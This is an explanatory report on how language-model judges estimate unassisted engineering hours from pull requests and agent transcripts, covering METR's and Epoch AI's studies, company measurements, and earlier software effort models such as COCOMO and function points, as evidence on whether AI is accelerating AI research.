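# Model-judged effort estimates as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

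## What the estimates are and what they are used to show

In a model-judged effort estimate, a language model reads a finished piece of software work and estimates how many hours a skilled engineer would have needed to produce it without AI. Since late 2025, several research groups and companies have collected thousands of these estimates and compared them with the time people actually worked, to measure how much AI speeds up software engineering. Most of the interest is in engineers at the companies that build AI. If AI makes them much faster, it may be speeding up its own development, and safety policies and forecasts now depend on whether it does and by how much.

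### Commits, pull requests and judge models

Engineers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the current version of every file and the history of earlier versions. The history consists of commits, each a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message about what changed. On a shared project, an engineer normally makes commits on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring those commits into the main version. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and accept or reject it. Accepting it merges the change. Anyone with access to the repository can then look up the diff, the exact lines the change added and removed.

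A pull request can contain one commit or dozens, so hours per commit and hours per pull request usually differ. The two are the same when a project squashes each pull request into one commit on merging, as OpenAI does in the public repository of Codex, its coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with some independence). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, could therefore match commits to merged pull requests one for one when it applied the method there.

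A judge model is a language model used to assess material. Here it reads a pull request's title, description and diff, or in some studies the transcript of an engineer's session with a coding agent, and gives a single figure, the estimated unassisted hours. The figure is for an imagined person, whom Epoch AI's instructions describe as an experienced engineer who already knows the code base, works alone, and has only an editor, a compiler, documentation and a web browser. The judge estimates how much hands-on time that person would need to reproduce the exact change, excluding meetings and waiting for review.

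Estimates in hours are meant to put very different tasks on one scale, which simpler counts don't do. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a developer who uses Claude, the company's model, to write ten pull requests in a day. If nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change, the number of pull requests conveys very little about the work done.

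### Why the method appeared

The natural way to measure how AI affects engineers' work is to run an experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which surprised many people.

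METR started a second round in August 2025, eventually with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined the design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The lower pay probably contributed, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first round. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group.

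These gaps bias the estimated speedup downward, because the missing developers expect the most from AI and the missing tasks are those where it would probably have saved the most time. Becker and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a likely lower bound, and only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown. The problem also gets worse as the tools improve.

Experiments are still possible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a recent pilot, gave every participant AI, randomly assigning either a newer or an older model. This design keeps people willing to take part, but it measures the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain over working without AI.

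Code histories are plentiful and nearly free. Repositories keep every merged change with its date and author, and their histories include work from before coding agents existed, which an experiment begun today cannot observe. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on 300 million work events from 718 firms, including coding activity on GitHub, tickets and calendar entries. Transcripts of agent sessions also accumulate as a by-product of work, and METR tried out a judge model on its own staff's transcripts because experiments were becoming so expensive.

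Another reason is secrecy. The most informative data about AI companies are held inside those companies, and outsiders who see them often cannot share them. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A public repository such as Codex is one of the few places where anyone can check the arithmetic.

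The histories have no control group. They record what people produced with AI, but not how long the same people would have taken without it. The judge model estimates that time, so the whole method depends on how accurate its estimates are.

### Time taken, time saved and value

Suppose an engineer spends four hours with a coding agent on a change, and a judge model estimates that the same change would have taken 12 hours without AI. This comparison raises three different questions that are easy to confuse.

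The work took four hours, which someone with a stopwatch could have confirmed. How long the work took is the only one of the three questions that observation can answer directly, and agents have made even that harder. Developers told METR that they often switched to an unrelated task while an agent was running, which left them unsure how much time to count toward each task.

The 12 hours is an estimate of how long the change would have taken without AI. Nobody made the change without AI, so there is no recorded time to check the estimate against. The model judge can be tested only on other work, where people did the task by hand and logged how long it took.

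Neither figure measures how much the change was worth. It might fix a fault that was holding up a large experiment, or it might add a dashboard that few people will use. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, they estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Such work can take many hours to reproduce by hand and still be worth little, since nobody thought it worth those hours before AI.

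### From a code change to faster research

The argument that leads from merged code to faster AI research has four links, and every one of them needs its own assumption.

Estimating unassisted hours from a code change assumes that the diff and its description contain enough information to recover the effort behind them, and that the judge model's errors do not vary with the kind of change or the period it comes from. Effort often leaves no trace in the code. For example, an engineer can spend two days hunting for a bug and then fix it in one line. Researchers can test these assumptions by giving a judge model work for which recorded time exists.

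The time savings factor is the estimated unassisted hours divided by the hours people actually spent on the same work with AI. In the example it is 12 / 4 = 3. Anthropic often expresses this as a percentage saving, which is one minus the time with AI divided by the time without it. A factor of 3 is a saving of 67%, and the 80% saving in Anthropic's 2025 paper corresponds to a factor of 5. The factor is meaningful only if the four hours cover all the work on the change, including reading and correcting what the AI wrote. Commits don't record working time, so METR inferred it from when its staff typed messages to the agent. Epoch AI skipped the division and counted the days on which one person's merged work came to more than 24 estimated hours. The factor also depends on how closely the engineer imagined in the estimate resembles the real one. People mostly do the tasks they specialise in,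 as METR points out, and would need less time for them than a generic experienced engineer, so the factor tends to come out too high.

Uplift is how many times more valuable output a person produces in a given time because of AI. Suppose an engineer spends four hours with AI on work that a judge model estimates would have taken 12 hours without it. The time savings factor is 3, but the uplift is 3 only if the engineer would have done the same work anyway and AI helped just as much with the rest of the day. If the engineer spent another four hours in meetings, where AI made no difference, the day yielded what would once have taken 12 + 4 = 16 hours, and the uplift is 16 / 8 = 2. If half of the 12 estimated hours were also for extras of no real value, the useful total falls to 6 + 4 = 10 hours, and the uplift to 1.25. METR reasons along these lines and calls the time savings factor a soft upper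 bound on uplift. The bound is soft because AI might, in principle, help even more with work outside the coding sessions, although METR doubts this was true of its own staff. A better judge model could estimate the hours more accurately, but even an exact count would not show whether anyone needed the work.

Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. Estimating it from uplift requires knowing how much faster progress becomes when staff produce more. Doubling what staff produce is unlikely to double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments and on people's judgement about which experiments to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes code output, coding speedup, a researcher's overall uplift and the speedup of research and development. To convert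 uplift into research speedup, Kwa uses a rough rule from the analyst Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with labour uplift raised to the power 0.55 and computing power accounts for the rest. If the whole staff had the same uplift as the engineer in the example, an uplift of 2 would give an acceleration of about 1.5, and an uplift of 1.25 would give about 1.1.

The exponent is a guess, but there is evidence that productivity gains do not fully translate into faster progress. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised coding productivity in the 718 firms they studied, but that the gains did not fully pass through to software output. They attribute this to code reviews, which took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster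 and run more experiments, but that the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind those measures. The same 12-hour estimate is therefore compatible with a threefold acceleration, if every assumption holds perfectly, and with an acceleration of about 10%.

### What AI companies publish

No AI company appears to have published a figure for its own engineering in model-estimated hours per commit. Several have published similar figures, but in different units.

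For Anthropic's 2025 paper, Claude estimated how long the task in each of 100,000 conversations from the company's public chat service would take a person without AI, and the average was about 1.4 hours. The users were customers in every kind of occupation, and few of them were building AI. For its own staff, Anthropic has reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That figure, which Kwa analyses at length, counts lines of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts hours instead, and reports that interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August. The agents' hours measure how long they ran, not how long a person would have needed to do the work.

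OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This figure is related to effort estimates, but it measures the success rate on tasks of a given length, not the total hours saved. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures output in lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability.

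The most similar commercial estimate is in Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has a model estimate how many engineering hours each completed session was worth, then uses engineers' salaries to convert those hours into money. The purpose is to show customers what they got for their spending. The available source for estimated hours per merged change at a leading AI company is Epoch AI's analysis of Codex, which comes from outside the company.

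### Who relies on such numbers

Evaluators, AI companies and forecasters use figures for uplift or acceleration, which can be based partly on estimated hours. These figures inform major decisions, though few if any of those decisions rest on judge models alone so far.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in November 2026, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra believes that it already has. METR, an outside reviewer, judged it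 plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Because the dramatic acceleration threshold is a doubling, whether Anthropic has met it can depend on whether a time savings factor of 3 corresponds to an acceleration of 3, 1.5 or 1.1.

Forecasters use the same quantities as inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named coding uplift its favourite basis for predicting the full automation of coding. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, largely because of METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic. Governments and the public may soon have more figures of this kind, since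 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs.

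## How a language model estimates hours from code changes

To estimate hours from a code history, researchers must decide whose work to include and which day to assign each hour to, among other things, and research teams have made these choices differently. Two studies describe their choices in enough detail for others to repeat them. In February 2026, Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, estimated hours from transcripts of colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Epoch AI later adapted Deng's method to the public Codex repository, where it had the code and its history but no record of the coding sessions.

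### Choosing the people and the work

Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests, dating from April 2025, when OpenAI launched the repository, to mid-June 2026. They came from 497 accounts. Anyone can propose changes to a public repository, so Epoch AI limited its main analysis to 41 core contributors, whose pull requests carry GitHub's label for collaborators with write access. The label doesn't identify the team perfectly, because a person's status can change, but using it keeps occasional patches by outsiders from diluting the figures. The analysis also leaves out automated accounts, such as one that proposes updates to the libraries the code depends on.

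Deng used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff generated in January 2026, excluding confidential ones. The transcripts don't include work the staff did with other agents or in a chat window. Neither these transcripts nor the Codex sample represents AI research as a whole. METR evaluates models rather than building them, and the Codex repository contains product code, not the code OpenAI uses to train its models.

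Some merged code took no new work in the repository where it appears. The first Rust version of Codex, for example, was a single import of code written elsewhere. Other changes were relands, which engineers had merged, reverted and then merged again. A judge model that reads one pull request at a time cannot detect that the work was done elsewhere or has already been counted. Epoch AI therefore removed pull requests whose titles identified them as imports or relands. This removed six pull requests and did not change the trend, but it would have missed any imports or relands that their titles did not identify. Changes that engineers later reverted for good still count in full.

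Generated code is a bigger problem, because tools write many of the files in a modern repository, such as the lists that fix the exact version of every library. *The standard coder* (Wright and Ziegler, 2019), an earlier attempt to measure commits in hours, first filtered out generated and third-party files. Epoch AI left them in and instructed the judge models to count only the small amount of human time needed to produce them. This avoids writing filters, but the result then depends on the models recognising such files.

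Merging also serves as a rough test of whether the work succeeded. Transcripts have no equivalent, so Deng had the judge model infer success from the user's behaviour, counting both approval and moving on to a new topic without complaint. Cognition's judge assesses sessions with the company's own agent. If a session produced pull requests, Cognition keeps it only if at least one was merged. For sessions without a pull request, a separate classifier discards those that achieved nothing useful, removing between 1% and 20% of sessions depending on the customer.

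### What the judge model reads

For each Codex pull request, Epoch AI gave the judge models the title, the description, the number of lines changed in each file, the branch's commit messages, and a sample of the diff spread evenly across the changed files. All of this comes from the finished work and what its authors chose to write about it.

Deng's judge received more information. GPT-4o first condensed each of the agent's turns into a short summary of what the agent had done and the result, keeping the code diffs. GPT-5 then estimated the time from the condensed transcript, so its estimate could reflect the user's requests and corrections, as well as plans and explanations that never became code.

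Cognition's judge gets the most material, including the complete record of the agent's actions and background notes on the code base. In Cognition's tests, the number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation in users' estimates of how long the work would have taken them (measured on a log scale). A judge given only the agent's edits did better, but worse than one given the whole session. This suggests that a method like Epoch AI's loses useful information about effort. Cognition has a commercial interest in its estimator looking good, but no obvious one in this comparison.

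A transcript can also mislead the judge, because a long session can make easy work look hard. Agents take detours, recover from broken set-ups and write reports that no lone engineer would bother with. Cognition tells its judge to consider how a person would have reached the same result and to ignore the agent's retries. A judge that reads only the diff avoids this particular problem.

OpenAI has estimated time from users' requests instead of code changes. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5 mini, estimate how long an experienced person would need for the requests that a sample of individual users sent to Codex. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A request counts whether or not Codex fulfilled it, so these figures measure what users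 asked for rather than completed work. As a check, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 competitive programming problems, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The estimates were generally longer than those times, which is unsurprising given that only the fastest solvers were counted.

OpenAI also used estimated human time in September, to sort its researchers' agent tasks by difficulty before measuring how often the agents succeeded. Sorting only requires that harder tasks get longer estimates, while adding up hours, as Epoch AI and METR do, also requires that the estimates not be too high or too low overall.

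### The imagined engineer and the instructions

An estimate of unassisted hours depends heavily on who is assumed to be doing the work. According to *METR Long Tasks AI*, a set of reading notes on METR's 2025 study of long software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to complete METR's internal pull requests. The assumed familiarity with the code can therefore change an estimate by as much as the speedup attributed to AI.

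METR, like Epoch AI, bases its estimates on an engineer who already knows the code, which suits core contributors and staff working on their own projects. Cognition adjusts the level of familiarity to the session. If the user asks how parts of the system work, its judge adds the time a person would have spent finding out. Otherwise, it assumes someone who knows the overall architecture but not every function. It always assumes the necessary expertise, so when a backend engineer uses the agent to build a web page, the estimate leaves out the time they would have needed to learn web development. This is conservative, because people told Cognition that being able to work outside their expertise was one of the agent's main benefits. Cognition also subtracts whatever the user had already worked out, so the time to diagnose a bug counts if the user brings only a bug report, but only the time to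 carry out the plan counts if they bring a finished one.

In its prompt, Epoch AI asks the model to count the hours needed to understand the relevant code and to design, write, test and debug the change. It also warns the model not to judge by length. For example, a mechanical renaming across 500 lines is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. The model first summarises what the change does, then describes the steps an engineer would take, and finally estimates the total hours. Epoch AI tells it not to reach that total by adding up the steps, so that it doesn't count work common to several of them twice.

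METR's prompt is longer, because a transcript contains a great deal that should not count. Deng instructed the judge to give no time for:

- work that the user rejected, or requests that the user abandoned halfway;
- setting up and managing agents, which nobody would do without AI;
- the agent's explanations of code it had just written;
- repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided.

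For a long design document, the judge counts the time needed to arrive at the design, but not the time needed to write a document as long as the agent's. Five short examples show how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks for a plan for a feature, loses interest, and has the agent plan a different feature instead, so only the second plan counts.

These exclusions are sensible, and most of them lower the estimate. They may occasionally lower it too far, since engineers working without AI also abandon first attempts and introduce bugs. If an engineer without AI would have followed the same dead end, the comparison should include that time, but a judge that estimates only the net result leaves it out.

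Small changes to the prompt's wording seem to have little effect on how the estimates for different tasks compare with one another. Anthropic asked Claude about 1,800 conversations using several versions of its prompt, one referring to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a "skilled professional". The log correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93. However, correlations cannot show whether one wording produced consistently longer estimates than another. The same limitation applies when comparing estimates from different models.

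### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimate the hours for every Codex pull request, then took the median. If the three estimates are 4, 6 and 10 hours, the pull request counts as 6 hours, and it would still count as 6 if the highest estimate were 100. This protects the result when one model occasionally makes a very bad estimate.

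For each pair of models, the log correlation between their estimates was between 0.95 and 0.98, so they ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order and spaced them in nearly the same proportions. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Both can be true because a log correlation ignores constant factors. Suppose one model estimates three changes at 1, 2 and 8 hours and another estimates them at 2.5, 5 and 20. The logarithms of the second model's estimates are the first's plus log 2.5, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the totals are 11 and 27.5 hours.

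The number of days estimated at more than 24 hours of work depends heavily on how high the estimates run overall, and the median of the three models' estimates may still be too high or too low. The median also doesn't correct errors that the models share. All three received the same excerpts and instructions, and their training data probably included much of the same public text. If the effort behind a one-line fix left no trace in the diff, all three could estimate half an hour and be wrong.

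Anthropic's results show that a model's estimates can be much more consistent than accurate. Claude's estimates from different versions of the prompt agreed at 0.89 or better, but its estimates for a different set of tasks had a log correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48 with the time developers had tracked. The comparison is imperfect because Claude had only the title and description of each ticket for those tasks.

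Human experts, too, can agree without being right. In *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), Stanford researchers asked ten Java specialists, with more than ten years' experience each, to estimate how many hours they would need for each of 70 commits. Their agreement on the full job, including debugging, was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure applies to the average of the ten estimates, which is much steadier than any one expert's estimate. The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives only about 0.3 for a single expert.

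The researchers then trained a statistical model on the experts' answers, and its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the average expert's. The test was easier than it seems, because they held out one expert at a time rather than one commit, so the model had already trained on other experts' answers about the same 70 commits. More importantly, the study did not compare any of the answers with how long the commits actually took. It showed that software can reproduce experts' opinions about effort, which is useful if those opinions are accurate.

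Epoch AI also used 20 randomly chosen pull requests to check whether its estimates depended on how much reasoning the models did and how much code they could read. Letting the models reason at length changed the median estimate by 10.1%. Only one pull request changed bands, moving from the lowest to the next when its estimate rose from 5.5 hours to 6.0. Epoch AI then added file-reading tools and the full diff, and the median change from the previous test was 0%.

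These results are reassuring about cost-saving shortcuts, but they cover only 20 cases. Because the cases were chosen at random, they probably included hardly any of the very large changes that produce the most extreme days, and a sample of the diff leaves out the most when the change is very large. The extra tools also did not give the models anything like a session transcript, where Cognition found additional information about effort.

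A team that has people's own estimates can use them to correct a judge that consistently estimates too low or too high. The first version of Cognition's judge consistently estimated too low, so the company fitted a curve, h = 2.28 × m^0.923, where m is the model's estimate and h the corrected one. This raises an estimate of 1 hour to about 2.3 hours and an estimate of 10 hours to about 19. METR's judge mostly estimated too high compared with the 34 human estimates that Deng collected. The direction of the error can differ with the material and instructions, so a correction from one study cannot be assumed to work in another. Epoch AI applied no correction to Codex, and it cautions that METR's checks do not transfer to its own numbers.

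### From pull requests to days

Epoch AI divides each pull request's estimated hours equally among the days on which the contributor made commits for it. A pull request estimated at 12 hours, with commits on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, adds 4 hours to each of those days. The figure for a contributor-day is the sum of the shares from all of that contributor's pull requests. A day without commits does not appear in the data.

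This rule can assign more than 24 hours of work to a single day even when no AI was used. Suppose an engineer works by hand on one change for eight hours a day from Monday to Thursday and makes a single commit on Thursday evening. If the judge correctly estimates the total at 32 hours, the rule assigns all 32 to Thursday. Had the engineer committed every evening, the same work would have appeared as four eight-hour days, and the share of contributor-days above 24 hours would have been 0% instead of 100%.

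Equal division can also hide extreme days. If an engineer using AI fixes a typo on Monday and produces 30 hours' worth of code on Tuesday, both in the same pull request, the rule assigns 15 hours to each day. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has nothing to check this approximation against.

Working time is generally hard to recover from commit dates. If someone commits at five on Friday afternoon and again at ten on Monday morning, the gap is 65 hours, but the work in between may have taken one hour. Wright and Ziegler tried to estimate working time for about 500,000 commits by 20,000 developers. They trained a model on the timing of each developer's commits to estimate the probability that the person was coding in any given minute. They had no record of when real developers were coding, so they tested the method on simulated ones. With at least 100 commits per developer, inferred and true coding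 times correlated at roughly 0.7.

They also said the method would fail if a developer worked on several branches at once and switched between them without committing. That was a special case in 2019, but heavy users of coding agents now work much like this. The METR employee with the highest time savings factor often had more than ten terminal sessions open and moved frequently between projects.

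### What Epoch AI found in the Codex repository

Among the 41 core contributors, the share of contributor-days at the higher levels changed as follows. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
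| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Epoch AI's main comparison is between the second quarter of 2025, when 2% of contributor-days reached an estimated 24 hours, and the second quarter of 2026, when 8% did. The 2025 figure is a weak baseline because it represents only two of 101 contributor-days. The second half of 2025 is a better one. Judging by the percentages, 9 of exactly 1,000 contributor-days reached 24 hours in that half-year, compared with 116 of 1,757 in the first half of 2026. The share rose about sevenfold, from 0.9% to 6.6%, and most of the change came after the start of 2026.

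The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they don't account for dependence between contributor-days or for any error in the judges' estimates. The same 41 people supply all the contributor-days, and a single very large pull request can push several days over the threshold.

Commit habits alone probably don't explain the increase. Work bunched onto a single day rarely reached 24 hours in late 2025, so contributors would have had to start committing much less often to produce the increase, unless the changes themselves grew. AI may have made large changes easier, or the project may have reached a stage that called for them, and the table doesn't show which. The table also has no baseline from before AI, because the repository began as the home of a coding agent and its developers could use such tools from the start. The figures therefore show at most how the effect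 of AI has changed since 2025.

Epoch AI says the trend is consistent with growing uplift. It describes the hours as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

### What METR found in its staff's transcripts

Deng estimated how long people actually worked by dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 fall into two windows and count as 20 minutes. A window counts only once, even if the person wrote to several agents during it.

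The measure can overstate or understate the time a person spent. A message that took ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes, but half an hour spent reading the agent's output without replying can count as nothing. The measure also omits time spent reviewing the code elsewhere, which makes the time savings factor too high. Some messages that look human might come from other agents, so Deng read 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious cases.

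Dividing the judge's estimated hours by the time worked gave a time savings factor for each of the seven people. The best single estimates ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 after Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running more agents in parallel may have caused the higher savings, but with seven people it is hard to separate this effect from differences in the work they chose.

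One of that person's sessions had a factor of 196. It had two messages, which asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes. Few people would evaluate 23 tools by hand. The example resembles what *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls a "Cadillac task", where AI speeds up the new task far more than it increases the value of what gets done.

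The judge's mistakes are another reason Deng treats the factors as soft upper bounds on uplift. The judge tended to count a session as successful when the user simply closed it without complaining. Because it read each transcript separately, it could also credit work that the user undid in the next session, or count a failed attempt and its retry as two achievements. When Deng asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work, every answer was below the corresponding estimate, and most were below its 90% interval. People are poor judges of their own speedup, so these answers don't settle whether the estimates were too high. Deng claims only that the method should distinguish between savings of 1, 10 and 100 times.

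METR's figures also show that the two designs can give very different results for the same person. Multiplying each person's average daily hours with Claude Code by their factor gives a rough daily total of estimated unassisted hours. For the top user, this is 11.3 × 11.6, or about 130 hours, far above Epoch AI's 24-hour threshold. The second-highest total is about 26, and the other five are below 20. The person with the lowest factor, 2.1, used Claude Code for about 1.3 hours a day, for a total of under 3 hours. On that measure, AI more than halved the time the work took, but such a day would fall in Epoch AI's lowest band. Someone can also cross the 24-hour threshold by working a longer day at the same factor.

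## Why the size of a code change does not give its effort

Size is the easiest thing to measure about a code change, and a change of 5,000 lines usually takes longer than one of 50. But researchers have tried to calculate effort from size since the 1960s, and they have found that pieces of software of the same size can differ several-fold in the effort they took. AI has made effort even harder to estimate from size, because it can produce lines of code with very little effort. A judge model is useful only if it estimates effort better than a line count does.

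### Boehm's formula

Serious research on software costs began in 1965 with a study of 104 attributes of 169 projects, according to Boehm, in *Software development cost estimation approaches*. Several cost models followed in the 1970s and early 1980s. The best known is Barry Boehm's own COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model) from 1981, whose main version has the form:

effort = a × size^b × cost drivers

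Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of delivered code. The multiplier a and the exponent b depend on the kind of project. For a small team doing familiar work, a is 3.2 and b is 1.05. For software that has to fit tightly around particular hardware or regulations, a is 2.8 and b is 1.20. Because b is above 1, effort grows a little faster than size. Doubling the size multiplies effort by 2.07 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

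The cost drivers are 15 multipliers for factors such as the complexity of the product, the reliability it needs and the ability of the staff. Each equals 1 on an ordinary project, so a small team writing 10,000 lines of familiar software needs 3.2 × 10^1.05, or about 36 person-months. If the product is very simple (0.70) and the analysts and programmers are very capable (0.71 and 0.70), the drivers multiply to 0.35 and the effort falls to about 12 person-months. If the product is very complex (1.30) and both groups are weak (1.46 and 1.42), the drivers multiply to 2.7 and the effort rises to about 97 person-months. The second project takes nearly eight times as much work as the first to produce the same 10,000 lines.

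Staff ability alone can change the estimated effort by a factor of four, which is another reason why the choice of engineer matters so much in a judge model's estimate. Boehm's model also includes a driver for software tools, its closest equivalent to AI assistance, which can change effort by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

Boehm tested the model on the same 63 projects used to build it, which overstates its accuracy. A version using size alone came within a factor of two of the true effort for 60% of the projects. With the cost drivers added, the model came within 20% for 68% of them. Size helps predict effort, but most of the precision came from facts about the product and the people, many of which a diff doesn't contain.

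Effort is probably even harder to estimate from size for a single change than for a whole project, because the errors have no chance to average out. A project of 10,000 lines consists of hundreds of changes, so a one-line fix that took two days is partly offset by 300 lines that somebody wrote in an hour.

### Counting functions instead of lines

Line counts also depend on how people write code. Suppose two teams build the same payroll system. One writes 15,000 lines in a wordy programming language and takes 15 months. The other writes 5,000 lines in a concise language and takes 8 months. The second team finished in about half the time, but it looks less productive when measured by lines per month, with 625 against the first team's 1,000. Line counts can similarly understate the work of an engineer who replaces 400 tangled lines with 40 clear ones.

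In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points as a way around this. The person counting lists what the software does for its users: the inputs it accepts, the outputs it produces, the queries it answers, the files it maintains and its interfaces to other systems. Each item gets a weight based on its type and complexity. An average input gets 4 points, for example, and an average internal file gets 10. A system with ten inputs, six outputs, five queries, four files and two interfaces, all average, has 40 + 30 + 20 + 40 + 14 = 144 points, whatever programming language it is written in. A final adjustment of up to 35% in either direction accounts for general demands such as speed.

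Function points suit the business systems Albrecht had in mind. They work less well for a compiler or a program that trains a neural network, which may have few inputs and outputs but very difficult logic between them. They also work poorly for individual pull requests, because fixing a bug or making existing code faster usually adds no new function and so scores close to zero however long it took. A judge model is appealing partly because it can, in principle, account for both what a change does and how hard it was.

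### Good tracking and a bad level

*An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1987) tested four popular models on 15 large business projects. COCOMO and SLIM start from lines of code, while Function Points and ESTIMACS do not. The projects had already finished, so the models could use their true size instead of a prediction. A judge model reading merged code also has the true size.

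Kemerer measured each model's error as the gap between estimated and actual effort, divided by actual effort. The average error ranged from 85% for ESTIMACS to 772% for SLIM. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100% on this measure, so SLIM's average must be the result of large overestimates. The two models that didn't use lines of code had much lower errors, probably because their developers had worked with similar business software.

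The ranking changed when Kemerer measured how well each model tracked the differences between projects. After a simple statistical correction for level, SLIM explained 88% of the variation in actual effort, more than any other model. COCOMO also tracked effort better than the two models whose estimates had been closer to the actual level. Kemerer fitted the corrections to the same 15 projects, so they would probably do less well on new ones. Still, the results show that a model can distinguish large jobs from small ones very well even when its estimates of how many months they take are far off.

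The judges in the Codex analysis differed from one another in much the same way. Kemerer recommended that organisations collect records of their own past projects and calibrate the models to them. An AI company could do this with work from before coding agents. But calibrating on lines of code assumes that a line represents about as much work as it used to, and AI may have changed that.

### Inferring effort from version-control records

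Projects rarely record how long each change took, but they often know how much time each person worked in total. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (Graves and Mockus, 1998) uses these totals to estimate the effort of each change. Besides these totals, the method needs only the change history that developers already create.

Graves and Mockus, in *Identifying Productivity Drivers by Modeling Work Units Using Partial Data*, describe the problem as a table with a row for each change and a column for each month of a developer's time. They know how much the developer worked each month, which gives the column totals. They also know which cells must be zero, because nobody can spend time on a change before starting it or after finishing it. They don't know the row totals, which are the effort per change.

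The algorithm can start by dividing each month equally among the changes that were open. It adds up the provisional effort for each change and fits a statistical model of how that effort depends on things like size and purpose. It then uses the model to divide the months again, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. For example, a developer might spend 20 working days in March on a new feature and a bug fix of the same size. The first pass gives each 10 days. If the model fitted to all the data gives fixes 1.8 times as much effort as new code of the same size, the next pass gives about 7 days to the feature and 13 to the fix.

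Graves and Mockus found that, in the system they studied, fixing faults took 80% more effort than adding functions, after accounting for the size of the change. They also found that changes became about 20% harder each year as the system aged. At that rate, a change would take about two and a half times as much effort after five years as a similar change at the start.

Mockus's later work kept the same approach. *Measuring Domain Engineering Effects on Software Change Cost* measures the benefit of a new way of developing software by modeling the effort of small changes. It treats the purpose of each change and the developer's productivity as primary influences on that effort. A company that didn't account for them could mistake a run of easy changes, or the arrival of good developers on the project, for a benefit of the new method.

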